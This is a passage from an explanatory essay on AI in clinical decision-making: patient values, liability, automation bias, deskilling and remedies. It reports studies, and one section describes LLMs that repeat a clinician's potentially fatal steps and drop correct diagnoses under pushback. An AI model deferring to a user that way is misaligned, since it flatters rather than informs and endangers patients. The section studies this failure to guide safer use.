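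If *r* is that ratio and the further test is always right, testing is worthwhile once the chance of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *r*). The threshold is 2% for the first patient and 5% for the second. At 3%, the first should have the test and the second should wait, although their medical facts are identical. This example fits an older distinction that Howe and colleagues cite between "a question of facts" and "a question of personal values". A very good AI could estimate the chance of disease more accurately than any doctor, but the ratio has to come from the patient. An AI or a doctor that recommends the test without asking has assumed a ratio on the patient's behalf.

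Few people think about illness in ratios, so someone has to draw out their priorities in conversation. In principle, an AI could do this. Most of the evidence so far concerns an earlier step, helping people understand their options. Richter and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 rewrote pathology reports in simpler language. Patients' understanding scores were 7.98 out of 10 with the simpler version and 5.23 with the original, and consultations took 70% less time. Clinics could use the time saved to discuss what patients want, or to book more patients.

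For some decisions, an AI draft revised by a doctor may give the best explanation. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a Japanese study from 2026, used three fictional intensive care patients who were close to death. Readers compared answers to families' questions written by doctors, by an AI, and by an AI with a doctor's revisions, and they rated the revised drafts highly. But the ratings covered only the explanations, and neither study checked whether patients or families ended up with decisions that suited their own priorities, which is the outcome that matters here. GPT-5's weaker score for recognising uncertainty in the Reddit comparison also matters, because a patient who hears only a confident answer may not realise that there is a choice to make.

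### Who answers for a wrong diagnosis?

A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis can complain about a clinician, sue them, or at least demand an explanation. The clinician can also lose their licence, a penalty that can't be applied to an AI. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 review, reports that courts in the UK and Ireland had been reluctant to hold software developers liable, which tends to leave responsibility with the clinician who makes the final decision. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* argues that a responsible professional must remain identifiable whenever advice calls for clinical judgement.

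An AI's advice changes how people judge a doctor's decision. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults about a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Accepting advice to give standard care protected the doctor, but rejecting advice to give unusual care, and giving standard care instead, offered no similar protection.

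Jurors may judge radiologists more harshly for missing something that an AI found. In an experiment published in 2025, Bernstein and colleagues had mock jurors read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% sided with the patient, compared with 73% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. For the cancer, the figures were 64% and 79%. Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when they were told how often the AI raised false alarms.

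The arbitrators in the London mammogram study were usually right to overrule the AI, but jurors in a lawsuit would hear only about a case in which overruling it was a mistake. A radiologist who expects this has a reason to recall a woman they believe is healthy.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, point out that some legal systems rely on court-appointed experts instead of jurors. These experts are more likely than jurors to know how often that kind of AI raises a false alarm, and to ask if they don't know.

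## Can clinicians tell when the AI is wrong, and do they keep their own skill?

Clinicians who are responsible for the final decision need to know when to overrule the AI. They may accept bad advice, which is called automation bias, or reject good advice, which is called under-reliance. Warning them about one error can make the other more common. For example, if a warning about automation bias makes them more sceptical of all advice, they will also reject more good advice.

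Even specialists can have very strong automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from an AI, and deliberately made the suggestion wrong in 12 of 40 cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inexperienced radiologists in that study rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

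Wrong advice from a colleague might mislead doctors as much as wrong advice from an AI. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it had.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Many medical LLMs now cite sources so that doctors can check their answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether the citations help doctors decide when to trust the AI. The paper's system, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook up to three times, then gives the ten most relevant passages to an LLM, which answers and cites the ones it used. The LLM in the physician study was Llama-4 Scout, which a hospital can run on its own computers.

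The 46 physicians, who worked in dermatology in 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone. Then they saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported it, and kept or changed their own answer. Nobody told them that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Across 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

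Physicians' reactions to the advice depended heavily on whether they thought at least one citation supported it. The table covers only decisions in which CORA or the physician, but not both, was right at first.

| What the physician did | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

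A citation that seemed supportive made physicians more willing to accept advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. This was reasonable, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most physicians thought a citation supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. But a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without proving the answer, and physicians often failed to notice the difference.

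The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions, so they are imprecise. Chanda and colleagues also did not vary the citations at random. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, and those already convinced by the answer may have been more inclined to see support for it. The study had no comparison group, so some of the overall gain may have come from looking at each question twice.

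The AI alone would have been right in 644 of the study's 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have done better by copying its every answer. In 61 decisions they rejected correct advice when their own answer was wrong, and in 17 they gave up their own correct answer for wrong advice. The study did not measure which kind of mistake would have done more harm to a patient.

### Explanations that don't expose a faulty model

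Image-reading systems often explain a result with a heat map, which highlights the parts of the image that most influenced it. In principle, a clinician who sees the wrong area highlighted will know to ignore the result.

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians can tell when an AI is wrong in a randomised study published in 2023. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure, each with a chest X-ray. They judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Every participant saw three predictions from an ordinary AI model and three from a deliberately biased one, and a randomly chosen half also saw heat maps.

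The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that had learned to estimate age, though researchers presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heat map highlighted the collarbones and spine instead of the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

*Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy* reports that clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The table also shows the changes Healthcare Dive gives for each condition.

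| AI model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 64.0% |

The biased model had caused an 11.3-point drop. The heat maps reversed only 2.3 points of it, and that improvement could be due to chance. The AI models are old, but the result mainly concerns the clinicians. They had a visible clue that the model was wrong, and many either did not notice it or did not know what it meant.

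Heat maps may add little even when the AI is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

Wrong AI advice can still mislead clinicians who have been trained to evaluate it. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes a trial in Lahore by Qazi and colleagues in which all 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included evaluating its answers. In one case, a woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened through the day, and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a disorder of the link between nerve and muscle. The AI suggested a different disease, ALS, and cited a muscle test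 that was not in the case. Physicians with access to advice that was wrong in three of six cases averaged 73.3% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice was always accurate. Because everyone took the course, the trial can't show how much it helped.

### How radiologists weigh an AI's prediction

Under-reliance is harder to notice than automation bias, because a doctor who ignores good advice does what she would have done without it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied under-reliance in an experiment that gave professional radiologists an AI's prediction, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history made the radiologists more accurate, but the AI's prediction did not on average.

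Agarwal and colleagues compared the answers the radiologists gave with the ones they would have given if they had combined the evidence correctly. They found that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and wrongly treated it as independent of their own reading.

An AI's alarm adds no new evidence if it was triggered only by something the radiologist has already seen. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia before anyone looks at the X-ray, or odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it, which multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, or a 31% chance. The AI then raises an alarm, and its alarms are also four times as common in people with pneumonia. If the alarm is independent of the radiologist's finding, the odds rise to 16 to 9, or a 64% chance. If the same shadow alone triggered the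 alarm, the chance is still 31%.

A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight might double the odds of disease when its alarm should quadruple them, raising the chance from 31% to only 47%. The two mistakes can partly cancel out when she and the AI agree, but not when the AI has independent evidence that the patient is healthy. If that evidence should lower the chance from 31% to 10%, she will lower it only to 18%, and may treat someone who doesn't need it.

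Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case to either the radiologist or the AI, and seldom to both together. That is close to the separate roles that Rajpurkar, a co-author, proposed with Topol. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-analysed the data with a different method and again found that the radiologists neglected the AI's advice.

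Doctors may also underestimate how much AI models differ. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Trust the AI?*, asked 37 physicians to judge case analyses by several LLMs. The physicians thought more highly of models with higher scores on medical tests, but as scores rose, further gains improved their opinion less. They may have had good reasons, since the tests leave out things that matter in practice. But a doctor who sees little difference between a good model and an excellent one will probably overrule both about equally often.

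*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who used an AI in their ordinary work to look for clots in the lungs. They accepted its negative results more readily than its positive ones. Later scans were more likely to confirm their judgment when they had reported a clot that the AI had not flagged than when they had dismissed one of its alarms. Disagreements became much less common as radiologists gained experience with the AI, then levelled off. The decline could mean that they learned when the AI was right, or that they stopped checking so carefully.

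### When the clinician leads the AI astray

Clinicians can also mislead the AI. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 often repeated the diagnoses a clinician had already entered. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters when the clinician is wrong.

They ran 61 of the *New England Journal* cases 20 times each through 21 versions of eight LLMs, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken all of these. Each LLM first analysed the case alone. It then received the case with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps, and instructions to do its own analysis anyway. In one condition, the list came from an expert and contained the right diagnosis. In another, it lacked the right diagnosis and recommended steps that an inexperienced clinician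 might take, some of them dangerous.

The expert's list made the LLMs 20.4 percentage points more likely to include the right diagnosis, partly because they could copy from the list. The misleading list made them 5.4 points less likely to include it on average, but the drop varied widely between models. GPT-4o, from 2024, lost 29.8 points. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points when it answered without extended reasoning and 1.7 to 4.4 points when it reasoned more. Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

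The models also repeated harmful steps. Of the steps that experts thought could lead to a patient's death, GPT-4o repeated 78% in at least one of its 20 runs, GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro on its highest setting repeated 11%. These percentages are consistent with a total of only 27 such steps, so small differences between models mean little.

Lopez and colleagues then had a simulated clinician argue with the models. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong, and for a plausible but incorrect one if the model was right.

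| Model | Gave up a wrong diagnosis | Gave up a right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5, no extended reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, highest reasoning setting | 26% | 6% |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 12% | 7% |

The same trade-off therefore applies to the models as well as to clinicians. GPT-4o agreed with almost anything, so its agreement was useless as a check. GPT-5 with extended reasoning was hard to mislead but also hard to correct. A clinician who doesn't know which kind of model she is using can't judge how much weight to give its agreement.

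The clinicians in this study were scripted, and real ones may be less consistently wrong. But the study shows a weakness in using AI as a safety net. Clinicians most need a second opinion when their diagnosis is wrong, and if they share that diagnosis first, some models will be less likely to find the right one.

### Does a physician's review make AI worse?

The August 2026 *JAMA* article by Emanuel and colleagues goes furthest in opposing physician review. It argues that once AI alone is reliably better than physicians at a task, a physician who checks its work will usually make the results less accurate. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the article cites the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physician-AI teams did not outperform AI alone.

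The article gives two reasons. The first is algorithm aversion, the tendency to overrule an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. It appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among experts. The second is deskilling, in which clinicians who rely on AI may lose the ability to supervise it. The article also cites chess, where teams of humans and computers once beat computers alone but no longer do.

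In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), Emanuel said that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one.

A doctor's review raises accuracy only if she corrects more of the AI's answers than she wrongly changes. Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its mistakes that she corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that she wrongly changes. Then *c*(1 − *a*) must be greater than *wa*. The table shows how few right answers she can change before review stops raising accuracy, if she corrects half of the AI's mistakes.

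| AI's accuracy | Review helps if the doctor spoils fewer than |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1 right answer in 8 |
| 90% | 1 in 18 |
| 99% | 1 in 198 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,998 |

The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study fell short of this standard. They corrected 34% of CORA's mistakes but gave a wrong final answer in 10% of the cases it had got right. Since CORA was 87.5% accurate, their corrections could offset errors in just under 5% of those cases.

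But that study, like most of the evidence in the *JAMA* article, used written questions. Topol replied on X that the claim "remains unproven" because the studies were not done in real-world medicine. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, adds that hospitals have learned over decades that better scores on a measurable step do not necessarily mean better care. Ranji cites the Kenyan trial, where AI improved the notes but did not clearly reduce treatment failures. The warning is fair, but the trial tested clinicians with AI, not AI alone.

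In a comment on the oncologist Vinay Prasad's essay about the *JAMA* article, a reader argues that studies of written cases can't measure how well doctors check the facts in a patient's record. In a written case, someone has already checked the facts, so the doctor can correct only the AI's reasoning. In a clinic, the record may contain an old misdiagnosis that every later note has copied, and the doctor may be the only one who tries to find out whether it is right. Prasad's view is closer to the *JAMA* article's. He thinks it entirely possible that doctors will make an AI's decisions worse, but sees little value in arguing about the future.

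Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, also accepts the main premise for cases with tidy facts. But he compares doctors to hotel doormen, who do much more than open the door, as a hotel discovers after it installs an automatic one. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Wachter published a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler, a co-author of the article. They argue that keeping a less accurate doctor in charge of a diagnosis might kill someone, unlike keeping a doorman.

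They also dispute the Oxford trial in which people using a chatbot did badly, because its participants were describing somebody else's illness from a script. They argue that a person who really had the worst headache of their life would have said so. Against the trial, they cite a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real online visits, in which an AI questioned the patient and recommended treatment before a physician took over. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77% of visits and the physicians' in 67%. This is better evidence than a written case, but the researchers did not know whether the physicians had looked at the AI's recommendations, so the study does not show that physicians made those recommendations worse by reviewing them.

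Parsons and Rodman defend a different role for physicians. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but argue that a human must still weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk of treatment and take responsibility for the result. A doctor could do all this without questioning the diagnosis, so their position conflicts less with the *JAMA* article than it first appears.

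Some critics focus on the authors' financial interests. The two Khoslas have interests in AI companies, and The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* points out that Emanuel is a partner in an investment firm with health care holdings. This is a reason to check the evidence carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the arithmetic is correct.

### Fewer adenomas after three months with AI

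The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four centres that began using AI to find polyps at the end of 2021. After that, endoscopists had the AI on some dates and not others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

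| Period | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. After adjustment for factors such as the patient's age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

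A loss of skill is one explanation. Endoscopists who expect the AI to draw a box around each polyp may search less actively. In a 2022 experiment by Troya and colleagues, endoscopists who watched recorded colonoscopies moved their eyes less when the AI was on and more often mistook normal tissue for a polyp.

But the Polish study did not randomly assign endoscopists to work with AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and a heavier workload might have made endoscopists less thorough. The patients may also have differed in ways the adjustment missed.

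Another reason for doubt is that detection was lower after AI arrived even when endoscopists were using it (bottom row of the table). If lost skill explained the whole fall, they must have lost more in three months than the AI could make up for, which would be remarkable after 2,000 colonoscopies each. A real but smaller loss of skill, combined with a change in patients or workload, would fit the figures better.

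If some of the loss is real, the Danish trial may have exaggerated the AI's benefit. It alternated two weeks with AI and two weeks without, so its endoscopists may have performed worse in the weeks without AI than if they had never used it. A convincing test would randomly assign endoscopists to start using AI at different times and regularly measure how well all of them perform without it.

### Learning with AI from the start

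Trainees who always have AI may never acquire skills that experienced endoscopists can lose. That could leave them less able to resist wrong suggestions from AI. In Dratsch's experiment, inexperienced radiologists were much worse at this than very experienced ones.

Good results with AI do not show that a trainee is learning. The medical students in the rheumatology trial by Roemer and colleagues diagnosed more accurately with an LLM, but nobody tested them afterwards without it. The clearest experiment to include such a test was in school mathematics. Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 Turkish pupils practice sessions with ordinary GPT-4, with a version that gave hints but not answers, or with no AI. Ordinary GPT-4 raised practice marks by 48%, but in a later exam without AI these pupils did 17% worse than those who had practised without AI. The hint-giving version raised practice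 marks by 127%, and its users did about as well in the exam as pupils who had practised without AI.

Medical students can learn from AI if it teaches them what to look for. In *Artificial intelligence-based education assists medical students' interpretation of hip fracture* (2020), Cheng and colleagues tested 30 students on X-rays of the pelvis. Half of them practised with an AI that highlighted the fracture. Their scores rose from 75.7% to 88.9% with the AI's help, and were still 84.9% when they worked without it. The other students' scores rose from 75.9% to 78.7%. But the AI group had an extra round of practice, and the test followed soon after, so the study can't show how much of the improvement was due to the AI or how long it lasted.

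Both experiments suggest that the design of the software matters more than whether trainees use AI at all, but both were far shorter than a doctor's training. Emanuel thinks medical schools should stop teaching some things that AI will always do better. But he also told Southwick that hospitals will need skilled doctors when a power cut or cyberattack takes their computers offline, which means someone will have to train those doctors and keep them in practice.

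### Testing the remedies

A common proposal is for clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This keeps them from steering the AI, and Lopez and colleagues recommend a similar separation, in which the model produces its list before the clinician enters theirs. Committing first is less effective at preventing clinicians from being swayed by a wrong answer. All the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study committed first, and they still gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one.

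Committing to an answer first may also make clinicians stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues tested this practice on 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Committing first therefore reduces automation bias but increases under-reliance, which does more harm than good if the AI is more accurate than the clinician.

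The evidence is better for showing uncertainty, especially when the clinician shows it to the AI. Lopez and colleagues added a sentence to the clinician's message saying that she was not confident in her reasoning. With GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, this restored the accuracy lost to the misleading list, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the model's lists became slightly better than without any clinician. An expert's list still helped. Software could add the sentence automatically. It was less reliable against the most dangerous advice. GPT-5 repeated 41% of the potentially fatal steps at least once without the sentence, and between 37% and 52% with it, depending on the wording.

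A majority vote removed more of the potentially fatal steps. The researchers kept only the steps that a model recommended in more than half of its 20 runs. Averaged across all the models, the share of potentially fatal steps that got through fell from 32% to 5%. The vote also removed about a fifth of an expert's helpful steps, so a hospital would lose some good advice in exchange for safety, and would pay for 20 answers instead of one.

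Some evidence also supports having the AI express doubt to its user. In *I'm Not Sure, But...* (2024), Kim and colleagues had 404 members of the public answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a statement of uncertainty, people agreed with it less and were right more often, although they still accepted some wrong answers. The study did not test clinicians. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment received the AI's predictions as probabilities and still misjudged how much weight to give them, so showing clinicians a probability may not be enough.

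The usual proposal for keeping skills is regular practice without AI. After AI was introduced, the Polish endoscopists still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, but detection in those colonoscopies was lower than before. If the drop was a loss of skill, working without AI about half the time did not prevent it.

Aviation has dealt with this problem for longer, and its experience suggests that practice should concentrate on judgement. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off parts of the automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered while the automation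 was flying tended to do worse at these mental tasks. A radiologist might do a similar exercise with old scans whose diagnoses are known, some of them with a wrong AI reading that she has to catch. She would then find out how often she was right to overrule the AI, which she seldom learns in ordinary work.
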